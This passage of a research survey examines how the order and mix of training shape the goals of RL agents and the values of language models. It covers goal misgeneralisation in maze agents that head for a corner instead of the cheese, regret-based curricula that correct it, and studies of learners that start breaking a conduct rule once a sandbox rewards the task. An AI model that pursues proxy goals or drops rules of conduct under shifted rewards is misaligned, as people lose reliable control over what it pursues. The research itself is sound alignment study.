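w + [(V − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

where v is the object's value at the start of the stage and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of Sᵀφ. In geometric terms this is a projection. Many settings of w would give the object a value of exactly V, and training moves w to the nearest of them.

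The effect of order shows up even in the simplest case, where S is the identity matrix, so each feature affects only itself, and all values start at zero. When the object's current value falls short of V, training splits the difference equally between its two features.

Suppose an agent trains on a red cross and then on a red ring. The first stage gives V/2 to red and V/2 to the cross. The red ring therefore starts the second stage worth V/2 because of its colour. The shortfall is V/2, so red and the ring gain V/4 each. The table shows the result for both orders. These values are calculated from Brown and Young's equation, not measured in agents.

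| Training order | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross in total | Red ring in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75V | 0.5V | 0.25V | 1.25V | V |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75V | 0.25V | 0.5V | V | 1.25V |

Red ends with the same value in both training orders, but the values of the cross and the ring swap. The model agent prefers whichever object it trained on first, because the second stage raised the value of red, which made the first object more attractive too.

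The example also reproduces the other main findings. The cross keeps its 0.5V through the second stage because no cross appears there (persistence). Red rises from 0.5V to 0.75V when it is repeated. The ring gets 0.25V, half of what it would have received in a first stage (inhibition). If the second object is a black ring instead, it shares no features with the red cross, and all four features end at 0.5V in either order.

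Brown and Young estimated S, τ and the starting value from their agents' choices. In the fitted model, the strength of a feature's effect on itself is 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red is stronger than the diamond but weaker than the cross, which fits the behaviour of the agents that trained on red diamonds and red crosses. S also captures what they call feature confusion, in which training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. For example, training on rings tends to lower the value of crosses.

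Repeating the worked example with all the fitted numbers gives a larger order effect. The value of the cross is 1.18 if the red cross comes first and 0.44 if it comes second, while the value of red is about 1.0 either way. When the model agent reaches one of the two objects, it would choose the red cross 68% of the time if it trained on it first and 39% if it trained on it second. These figures are again calculated from the model, and they show roughly how large an effect the fitted equation implies for one pair of goals.

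### What repetition would do

Brown and Young stopped after two stages, so the experiment doesn't show whether an order effect survives further training on both goals. The projection equation makes a prediction. Suppose the agent with the values 0.75V, 0.5V and 0.25V returns to the red cross. The red cross is now worth 1.25V, which is above the target, so training lowers red and the cross by V/8 each. Another stage on the red ring then raises red and the ring by V/16 each:

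| After stage | Goal | Red | Cross | Ring | Gap between cross and ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red ring | 0.750V | 0.500V | 0.250V | 0.250V |
| 3 | Red cross | 0.625V | 0.375V | 0.250V | 0.125V |
| 4 | Red ring | 0.688V | 0.375V | 0.313V | 0.063V |
| 5 | Red cross | 0.656V | 0.344V | 0.313V | 0.031V |

The gap halves with every stage. If the stages keep alternating, red approaches 2V/3, and the cross and the ring both approach V/3. An agent that starts with the red ring approaches the same values, so in this example the order effect eventually disappears.

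The result follows from a more general one about learning tasks in sequence. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied a linear model that learns each task completely before moving to the next. They showed that learning a task projects the model's parameters onto the set of solutions for that task, as in the Kaczmarz method, an old technique for solving systems of linear equations one part at a time. If some setting of the parameters solves every task, no projection moves the parameters further from the smallest such setting. In the maze example, the smallest setting that gives both objects a value of V is 2V/3, V/3 and V/3.

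Training can approach this common solution very slowly. Evron and colleagues note that there is no general limit on how long it takes, although the model's error on earlier tasks falls at a guaranteed rate if the tasks repeat in a cycle. In the maze example, the speed depends on how much the goals overlap. If two objects share one of their two features, the gap halves at each stage. If they had ten equally strong features and shared nine, the gap would shrink by only a tenth at each stage.

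*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves, for the same kind of linear model, that the error also falls when tasks come in random order instead of a regular cycle, and that no task has to repeat if the number of tasks grows without limit. This supports the ordinary practice of mixing training examples, at least where a linear model is a good approximation.

The model predicts that the gap will shrink because training on the red cross in stage 3 makes the maze agent value it less, which deserves some suspicion. The reward doesn't cause this drop, since an agent that seeks the red cross too eagerly still reaches it. The drop comes entirely from the term that favours randomness. PPO includes such a term, but Brown and Young gave it a weight of only 0.01 when they trained their agents. The fitted τ of 0.698 is a parameter of the simplified model and reflects how reliably the agents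 pursued their goals overall.

If training could only raise values, learning would stop after the second stage. The red cross would be worth 1.25V and the red ring V, so neither would fall short of the target, and the cross and the ring would keep their unequal values however often the agent returned to each goal. The simplified equation predicts that the order effect fades, but this small change to its assumptions would make it permanent. An experiment with four or six alternating stages could show which prediction is right.

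Replay could also change the result. PPO learns from recent experience and then discards it, so the agent gets no more practice at its first goal during the second stage. An agent with a large replay buffer might keep training on the first goal throughout the second stage, which would be closer to learning both goals at once. Brown and Young did not test such agents, but they list methods that learn action values, including one that uses replay, as future work.

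Brown and Young also suggest that training much longer on a single goal could reduce the influence of both salient features and earlier goals. They point to research in which networks first rely on easy patterns and learn more general ones only after extended training.

### How much the order adds

Only the order of goals differs in the worked example, but an agent's history also includes which goals it trained on. Brown and Young compared versions of their model that used different parts of that history. One version ignored the order of the stages, and another used only the last stage. They measured each version's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities match the agents' choices exactly and grows as the mismatch increases.

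| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Order ignored | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

When the models are fitted to all the agents, ignoring the order raises the error by 0.0021, while ignoring the first stage raises it by 0.0528, 25 times as much. The increase from ignoring order is so small that it could be noise. In a test on held-out agents, the errors were 0.1532 for the full model and 0.1554 for the model without order, each with a standard error of about 0.003. The full model correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 87.1% for the model without order and 77.3% for the model that used only the last stage.

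Knowing every goal one of these agents trained on is therefore very useful for predicting what it will pursue, much more so than knowing which goal came first. Someone who knew only the final stage would predict badly, and someone who knew only the reward rule, which is the same for every object, would have no basis for predicting which colours and shapes the agent prefers.

The average is small partly because of the mix of agents. Single-stage agents have no training order. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, eight trained on the same object twice and 48 trained on objects with nothing in common. The other 40 had the kind of overlap that produced strong order effects. A large effect in those 40 would be diluted in an average over all 298 agents.

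The model that ignores order can also make a prediction that is only slightly wrong for both agents. In the worked example, learning both goals at once would give V/3 to the cross, which lies between the 0.25V and 0.5V from the two sequences.

Order matters more in the last column of the table, where Brown and Young fitted the model's parameters only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of agents with two. Ignoring order raised the error by 0.0167, about a fifth of the 0.0793 increase from ignoring the first stage. One likely reason order mattered more is that the parameters could not adjust to two-stage agents to make up for the missing information.

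Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a relatively small part of the variation in preferences. They add that their model may not fully capture how order works. Its error of 0.1513 is well above the 0.1247 they got by fitting separate feature values directly to each agent's choices, so about 0.027 of the error comes from predicting those values from the training history. Some of that may come from order effects that the projection equation gets wrong, and some from chance differences between runs. The two can't be separated with only one seed per sequence.

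## Curricula that change which goal is learned

Brown and Young reversed the order of two goals to see what their agents would come to prefer, but people usually design curricula to help an agent learn a hard task sooner, or learn it at all.

A curriculum can affect how fast an agent learns, how well it performs when training ends, and what it pursues in situations that training did not cover. If a curriculum helps a cleaning robot reach a good score in half the time or finish with a higher one, we still can't tell whether the robot would head for dust or for blue doors in a new building.

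Most studies measure speed and final performance. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, surveyed the field and described four common measures:

- Time to threshold is how much sooner the agent reaches a chosen level of performance on the final task.
- Asymptotic performance is how well it does after learning has levelled off.
- Jumpstart is how much better it does at the very beginning of the final task.
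- Total reward is how much it collects during training up to a fixed point.

All four depend only on the reward the agent collects, so they cannot separate goals that earn the same reward.

### Choosing mazes by regret

The closest evidence on goals comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues. They trained agents in mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" was a proxy goal, one that leads to much the same behaviour as the true goal in most of training. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

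Their curriculum selects mazes by *regret*, the gap between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent actually gets:

regret(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the maze, π is the agent's policy, and V is the expected discounted return. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the discount factor is 0.999, as in their experiments. The best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. An agent that runs to the corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is about 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner, the same agent takes the best route and its regret is 0.

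Ordinary training barely penalizes this failure when few mazes separate the goals. If one maze in 1,000 separates them, an agent that always runs to the corner loses less than 0.001 of return on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that when returns lie between 0 and 1 and the share of separating mazes is at most ε, some policy that pursues the proxy goal comes within ε of the best average return. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

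They then considered a different objective, in which the agent minimises its regret on the worst mazes an adversary can choose. A perfect policy has zero regret in every maze, so a policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε in any maze, including those with the cheese away from the corner. This guarantee assumes that the agent can see the whole maze and that the adversary can choose any relevant maze.

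### How the curriculum finds rare mazes

Practical methods only approximate this objective. One of them, prioritised level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 mazes. At some steps, it draws new mazes, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest regret. At other steps, it trains the agent on stored mazes. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so these mazes accumulate in the store and the agent trains on them more often.

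A second method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored mazes, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, the edits could not move the cheese, so they could produce more of the rare mazes only from ones ACCEL had already found.

Both methods estimate regret, which depends on the best possible return. In place of that, the practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the maze. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the true maximum with a route-finding algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but rarely in a realistic task.

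Choosing the mazes with the lowest return fails, though it might seem simpler. Under most training conditions, about 80% of the mazes stored this way had cheese that no agent could reach. Such mazes have low return but no regret, because even a perfect agent would get nothing.

### Results under the same reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with random sampling from a fixed mixture of mazes. In a given task, all the agents learned by PPO with the same reward function and number of training steps. They varied the share of separating mazes in the mixture from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

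With random sampling, agents tended to pursue the corner until about 10% of the mazes separated the goals. Every regret-based method produced agents that sought the cheese at 1%, and some methods did at lower shares. In a second task, where the proxy was a dish that usually lay in the same place as the cheese, random sampling produced agents that sought the cheese from about 1%. In a third task, a version of the one in which Langosco and colleagues' agents collected surplus keys, random sampling again worked only from about 10%.

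ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every share above zero. The agents that failed still performed well in ordinary mazes and reached the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere, so incompetence alone does not explain their failures.

The results with practical estimates were less consistent. Each method failed once the separating mazes became rare enough. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. The informative levels had ten keys and only three chests, so agents seldom achieved a high return in them by chance. As a result, the highest recorded return was too low, and the estimate understated the agent's regret. Some otherwise successful agents also ignored the cheese in particular parts of the maze.

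If the training mixture contained no separating mazes, prioritised replay had none to select. ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could move the cheese, but those edits added information that the original mixture lacked.

Longer training reduced the difference in only some cases. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training with random sampling from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When one maze in 1,000 separated the goals, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. When such mazes were rarer, the extra training brought diminishing returns, and most regret-based methods did better after 200 million steps than random sampling did after 1.5 billion.

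### A different mix or a different order

These experiments show that agents trained with the same reward function can learn different goals depending on how a program selects their training mazes. They don't show that the order of the mazes causes the difference, because a regret-based curriculum changes both how often and when the agent sees each kind of maze.

The random-sampling results suggest that the mix of mazes accounts for much of the curriculum's effect. With enough separating mazes, agents learned to seek the cheese even when the mazes came in random order, just as randomly placing a small share of the coins changed what CoinRun agents pursued. Researchers could test this further by recording every maze that the curriculum selected, shuffling the list and training a new agent on it. If the new agent also sought the cheese, the original order would have been unnecessary.

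Later work has mainly tried to make automatic curricula better at finding useful levels. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and propose an estimate that identifies them more reliably. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered.

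That second criterion could be a poor way to correct a proxy goal. An agent that always runs to the corner may never reach cheese elsewhere, so the program could classify the most informative mazes as too hard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this kind of selection in connection with goal misgeneralisation.

### Easy first, hard first or random

Supervised learning allows a cleaner test of order, because the examples don't depend on what the learner does. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They ranked the images by difficulty and gradually enlarged the training set, adding images from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest, or in random order. In their main experiments they tried 180 schedules for each order and ran every schedule with three seeds.

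Many curricula beat the average of ordinary training runs. Because the best of 180 schedules will look good partly by luck, Wu and colleagues also compared the curricula with the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs, and no order or schedule was significantly better. Showing the hard images first made the networks learn those images sooner but barely changed final accuracy.

Easy-first training helped when Wu and colleagues cut training from the standard 35,200 updates to 1,760 or 352, and when they gave some of the images wrong labels. With 20% or 60% wrong labels, however, the best schedules left out the mislabelled images throughout training, so the benefit came from the choice of data. Even in the other runs, images added to the training set early were used in more updates than those added late.

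These networks were trained on fixed images, and Wu and colleagues warn against generalising to very different tasks. Equally accurate networks could also disagree in ways their accuracy doesn't show, as the colour-channel agents did.

More recent comparisons with language models are also mixed. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained models to design neural networks. In most comparisons, the best score from random order was about the same as the curriculum's or higher. In the exception, the curriculum's best score was 0.322, against 0.258 for random order. Random order was less stable, and in one case a model produced no working designs in 15 attempts, though it is hard to judge from so few attempts how often that would happen.

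*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training orders in reinforcement learning on logical reasoning problems. Neither order did as well overall as mixing the problems uniformly. With both orders, models did relatively well on the problems they had trained on last, which could reflect recent practice more than any lasting influence of the first stage.

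### An order effect that outlasts recent practice

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate those two explanations. In the experiment, 207 people classified drawings of bugs as good or bad. Each bug had three features. A rule based on one of them gave the right answer for six of the eight possible bugs, and the other two were exceptions.

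Everyone had 240 training trials and saw each bug the same number of times, but the trials came in one of three orders. Some people began with bugs that followed the rule and met more exceptions as training went on. Others had the reverse order, and the rest saw a steady mixture. Rubruck and colleagues also trained a small neural network on each person's exact sequence of trials. They then classified the strategy each learner used in a final test.

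| Order | People who used the rule and its exceptions | Networks that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Steady mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions first | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The rule-first order ended with a block in which half of the bugs were exceptions, while the last block of the reverse order had none. To check whether this difference explained the result, Rubruck and colleagues retrained the networks with the same extra block of 48 mixed trials at the end. The rule-first networks remained about four percentage points more accurate on exceptions than those trained on a steady mixture, down from about six. The disadvantage of starting with exceptions disappeared.

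So in the networks, recent practice explained the harm from one order but not all of the benefit from the other. Rubruck and colleagues attribute the benefit to how networks represent the bugs. A network that learns the simple rule tends to stop distinguishing the other two features, and the growing share of exceptions helps it recover them.

This is a much better test of order than the regret experiments, since every learner had the same examples in the same amounts. But training didn't leave the goal open. The exceptions appeared with correct answers, so feedback could have corrected a learner that followed only the rule. The extra block was also short, and the remaining advantage might shrink with more practice.

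### Intermediate tasks as routes to new solutions

When an agent collects its own data, an easier task can both speed up learning and lead the agent to behaviour it would never have discovered on the final task. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) developed Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), a program that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains an agent for each course.

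POET makes new courses by altering existing ones whose agents have done well enough. It also moves an agent to another course if that agent does better there than the course's current one. According to *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021), intermediate courses helped agents find ways of walking that they would not otherwise have found.

Training on an intermediate course can have a lasting effect even if the agent later trains only on the final one. An agent that starts on a difficult course may settle on a poor way of walking and gather data only about slight variations on it, much as Young and Sutton's agent kept turning left. If practice on an intermediate course gives it a better starting policy, the data it gathers by following that policy can sustain the better way of walking.

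POET provides evidence about skills rather than goals, because a clumsy walker and a good one may both be trying to make progress along the course. POET also adds new courses, so its success doesn't show that the same courses in another order would have worked less well.

Some curricula change the reward function too. Narvekar and colleagues give the example of Quick Chess, which teaches children the game in stages. The first stage has only pawns on a small board, and the next adds a king and the objective of keeping it alive. If an agent trained this way valued pawns unusually highly, the cause could be the earlier reward rather than the order of experience under a fixed reward.

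### When an early stage leaves a trace

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) studies a network simple enough to analyse with equations. The network has to learn which features of an example determine its label and which are irrelevant. The irrelevant features are all zero in easy examples and vary at random in hard ones.

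When the network used each example only once, starting with easy examples made it learn faster but had little effect on its final accuracy. When it trained on each stage until it stopped improving, the first stage had no effect, because the error in this model has a single lowest point that depends only on the last stage's data, and training reaches that point from any start.

Saglietti and colleagues then added a penalty for moving away from the weights learned in the previous stage. Suppose two networks, each with a single weight, begin the last stage with weights of 0 and 8, and the best weight for that stage's data is 4. Without the penalty, both end at 4. If the penalty pulls a quarter as strongly as the data, they end at 3.2 and 4.8. More training on the last stage will not close that gap, because each network has reached the minimum of its own combined objective.

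In the full model, this penalty turned the temporary benefit of a curriculum into a lasting one when only a small fraction of the features mattered. In that case, easy-first training gave the best final accuracy, generally followed by hard-first training and then training on everything together.

A deep network's loss doesn't have a single lowest point, so an early stage might affect the final network even without such a penalty. In the projection model of the maze agents, for example, the final values depend on the agent's earlier goal. The same could happen whenever several goals fit the training data equally well, because the last stage then doesn't favor another goal over the one the agent already has. Saglietti and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

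A task's position in a longer sequence may also matter. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) analyses a related linear model and finds that how the similarity of two tasks affects the error depends on whether the tasks come near the beginning or the end.

### The same episodes in a different order

To isolate the effect of order on goals, an experimenter would have to train agents on the same episodes in different sequences and then test what they pursue. The experimenter could start with the cheese mazes, recording a fixed set of episodes in which the cheese is away from the corner 1% of the time. One group of agents would train on those informative episodes first, another last, and a third at regular intervals. Every agent would process each episode the same number of times. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) uses a similar design to train language models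 in mathematics, with the data, training objective and budget all fixed, but it compares the models' performance, not their goals.

Several details could spoil the comparison:

- The learning rate should stay constant, or episodes would have more influence at some points in training than at others.
- The optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, often keeps a running average of earlier updates. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that curriculum studies rarely separate the effect of this average from that of the data, and suggests changing one while holding the other fixed.
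- Each set of initial weights should appear in every group.
- All the agents should finish with the same mixed block of episodes, as in the bug experiment, to reduce the effect of recent practice.

The experimenter would then stop all learning and put the agents in mazes with the cheese far from the corner. *PATH-Bench* (2026) uses a similar design, giving language-model agents a fixed test task after different controlled histories, but it scores success at the task. To test goals, the experimenter would also have to record where the agents went when they missed the cheese, and repeat the measurement after giving all the agents the same further training.

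An agent that learns only from recorded episodes may greatly overestimate the value of an action it can't try for itself, as the priming experiments showed. The experimenter could therefore run a second version in which the agents act for themselves in a fixed set of mazes, presented in different orders. If the groups ended with different goals only in that version, the order of the mazes would be affecting their goals by changing which experiences the agents collected.

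## When later training overwrites earlier values

Early experience can shape an agent's final values only if its effect survives later training. *Forgetting*, the tendency of recent training to overwrite earlier learning, is the opposite of primacy bias, although both can occur in the same network. For instance, Harwani and Zheng's narrow image classifiers lost most of what they first learned and still did worse on the next task.

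In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) studied how long early values last in learners that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an AI assistant faces this choice when a user asks for a confidential document. In the "human environment", people's judgments determine the reward. These judgments sometimes favour the task and sometimes the rule, but in some situations they never favour the task. In the "sandbox", an automated scorer always rewards the task. A violation is choosing the task in a situation where people never reward that choice.

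### A learner that counts rewards

The simplest learner in the study keeps a separate record for each situation. It takes the task action with probability

(1 + visits that rewarded the task) / (2 + all visits)

The 1 and the 2 give the learner even odds of choosing either action before it has any experience. The learner matches its choices to the frequency of rewards, instead of always choosing the action more likely to be rewarded, because Brennan and colleagues model a population of copies that all face the same reward at the same time. Only the copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce, so if every copy made the same choice, one unlucky round would wipe out the population.

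Suppose the human environment rewards conduct on each of the learner's first 100 visits to a situation, and the sandbox then rewards the task on n further visits. The probability of the task action becomes (1 + n)/(102 + n), which starts at about 1% and reaches one half when n is 100. In general, the learner needs as many contrary experiences to reverse a preference as it took to form it.

The first violation comes much sooner:

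| Early visits that rewarded conduct | Sandbox visits until the preference reverses | Sandbox visits until a violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

After N early visits, the chance of a violation on the nth sandbox visit is roughly n/N, so the chances over the first n visits sum to about n²/(2N). A violation becomes more likely than not when this sum reaches ln 2 (about 0.69), after about √(1.39N) sandbox visits. A hundredfold increase in early experience therefore delays the first violation only about tenfold.

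This weakness depends on how the learner turns its estimate into action. Brennan and colleagues also consider a population in which copies that decline a rewarded task still leave half as many offspring as those that accept it. The best policy is then never to take the task action until the estimated frequency of task rewards exceeds one half. After 100 early visits, a learner with this policy commits no violations in its first 100 sandbox visits.

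A designer can also make the learner's values harder to overwrite by starting it with a large number of imaginary visits that rewarded conduct. With 10,000 of them, it takes about 10,100 sandbox visits to reverse the learner's preference after 100 real visits. But if people reward the task 5% of the time, the learner would still choose it less than 0.5% of the time after 1,000 real visits.

### Persistence without an order effect

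The counting learner gives each experience the same weight whenever it occurs, so early experience has a lasting influence but its order makes no difference. If 100 visits reward conduct and 100 reward the task, the learner ends at exactly one half in either order.

By contrast, the limited-memory learner in Brennan and colleagues' example moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. After n sandbox visits, all its earlier experience has a combined weight of 0.9ⁿ, which falls below one half at the seventh visit. Seven sandbox visits are therefore enough to reverse its preference, however much experience it had before.

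Given the same 200 visits, this learner ends up taking the task action more than 99.99% of the time when the task rewards come last, and less than 0.01% of the time when they come first. The order effect is large, but it favours recent experience. When people's judgments change, this can be an advantage over the counting learner, which gives outdated rewards as much weight as current ones.

### Small networks with and without replay

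Brennan and colleagues then tested whether neural networks behave like either learner. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units. It received two numbers, one for the value of completing the task and one for the importance of the rule, and output the probability of taking the task action. Each number had twelve levels, which gave 144 situations. In 60 of these, the human environment never rewarded the task.

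Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and others learned by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. After every round, each network made four updates on batches of 64 observations. Without replay, each batch was 64 copies of the newest observation, while with full replay the network drew each batch at random from its entire history.

In the first experiment, the networks spent 20,000 rounds in the human environment, or about 139 visits to each situation, followed by 3,000 rounds in the sandbox, or about 21 visits. The table gives the average probability of a violation at the end, over five seeds:

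| Learner | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Counting learner | 0.13 |
| Prediction network, full replay | 0.12 |
| Prediction network, no replay | at least 0.99 |
| REINFORCE network, full replay | at most 0.0001 |
| REINFORCE network, no replay | 1.0 |

The prediction network with full replay behaved much like the counting learner, and its result ranged only from 0.10 to 0.14 across seeds. Brennan and colleagues found that the number of sandbox visits needed to reverse its preference rose almost in proportion to the length of the first stage, from 15 after about 14 early visits to 129 after about 139 and 1,197 after about 1,389. The prediction network without replay reversed after one visit at every length.

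REINFORCE pushes a network towards always taking the action that earns more reward. By the end of the sandbox stage, the full history of a typical forbidden situation contained 139 rewards for conduct and 21 for the task, so training with replay still favoured conduct.

Without replay, the prediction networks lost their early values before revisiting most of the situations. Their preference had already reversed at the first measurement, after 50 sandbox rounds, when they could have revisited at most 50 of the 144 situations. The counting learner changes only its record for the current situation, but a network uses the same parameters for every situation, so new training can overwrite values in situations it doesn't include.

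A small replay buffer gave little protection. Brennan and colleagues fitted the limited-memory rule to each network's behaviour to summarise how quickly it responded to the sandbox. The fitted response time was about 154 visits with full replay, 135 with a buffer of the latest 20,000 observations and 8 with a buffer of the latest 2,000. After 2,000 sandbox rounds, the smallest buffer contains no experience from the human environment.

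### The reverse order

In the second experiment, training began with 2,000 sandbox rounds and continued with 20,000 rounds in the human environment. The prediction network with full replay still had a violation probability of about 0.1 at the end, while the probability for the network without replay fell below that level within about 30 rounds. Replay therefore preserved bad early habits as well as good ones.

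The two experiments differ in more than the order of their stages, because the sandbox stage lasted 3,000 rounds in one and 2,000 in the other. The counting formula, which ignores order, gives a violation probability of 13.5% for the first set of visits and 9.6% for the second, so the whole gap between these figures comes from the number of sandbox rounds.

The reward also changes between stages. In the 60 forbidden situations, the sandbox rewards the action that people never reward, and the network's input doesn't indicate which environment it is in. A network that switches to the task action has correctly learned what the sandbox rewards. The experiments therefore show how long values last after the reward changes, but not whether a single fixed reward function can produce different values.

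### Fine-tuning a language model's opinions

Developers also train language models in stages. After a model has learned to predict text, *supervised fine-tuning* trains it to imitate example answers. *Preference optimisation* then trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as DPO did in the Llama priming test. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward function, and new preference data changes what the training favours. Experiments with these stages are therefore evidence about persistence, like the sandbox experiments.

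Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions that models expressed throughout both stages. They used two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, ranging from three to eight billion parameters. At regular points in training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

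Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions quickly, in a direction that depended on the examples. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers, hardly changed neutrality but raised support by 15 points.

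The datasets themselves had similar leanings. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples expressed support. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, and any lesson about immigration was incidental.

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with two common preference datasets and three methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO (a relative of DPO that does not compare the model with its starting version). They conclude that this stage caused little or no drift in values. Many of their results fit this conclusion, but some changes were sizeable. On climate change, for example, support rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

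They think the changes are generally small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually express similar opinions and differ more in length, tone or style. The training signal therefore has little to do with values.

### Preference data with a wider gap

To test that explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. In one version they marked the supporting answers as preferred, and in the other the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed, in percentage points, for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat:

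| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |
| DPO | +53 | +46 | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |

The DPO results show that a clear enough signal can override the opinions set by fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small changes to a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and they found that weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. The penalty preserves the effects of earlier training without storing any of its data, much like Saglietti and colleagues' penalty for moving away from earlier weights. SimPO has no such penalty, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that it changes opinions only modestly because its training signal fades once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

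The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of each method from the effect of its update size. DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as that of PPO or SimPO, which could account for some of DPO's larger effect.

PPO also changed some models substantially. When training favoured opposition, an Alpaca-trained model became 35 points more likely to oppose abortion and 54 points more likely to oppose progressive economic policies. Bhatia and colleagues list identical changes for Llama and Qwen, so one set is probably a misprint, and it is unclear which model these figures describe. Either way, PPO can replace the earlier opinions of one model even if it preserves those of another.

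### Five training paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions more precisely. They selected multiple-choice opinion survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They built training sets in which the share of answers from one group ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

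The researchers trained three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model samples several answers to the same question and learns to favour those with higher rewards than the rest.

Liu and colleagues measured how often a model agreed with each group, counting only answers that matched one of the two. The models tended to exaggerate the imbalance in their training data. If 70% of the examples came from one group and the model agreed with that group 85% of the time, the amplification would be 15 percentage points. The table gives averages over the three models and three pairs of groups, calculated from their results on questions that training covered:

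| Training path | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 16.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 8.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 |

The last two rows differ by 8.5 points, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of DPO and GRPO matters. But only the final stage used unbalanced data, so swapping the methods also changed which one trained the model on that data. GRPO amplified the imbalance less than DPO even when each directly followed fine-tuning.

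Earlier training still mattered when the final method was the same. A DPO stage on balanced data roughly halved the amplification during the GRPO stage that followed. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that the answers it samples during GRPO are nearly all the same. These answers then earn similar rewards, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from.

The amplification persisted when they repeated all five paths with two more random seeds. These runs are less informative about how easily later training can remove a preference, which they tested separately.

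### How hard an opinion is to remove

To test whether further training could remove a partisan leaning, Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. They continued training each version, varying the mixture of opinions in the final stage to look for one that would restore equal agreement with both parties.

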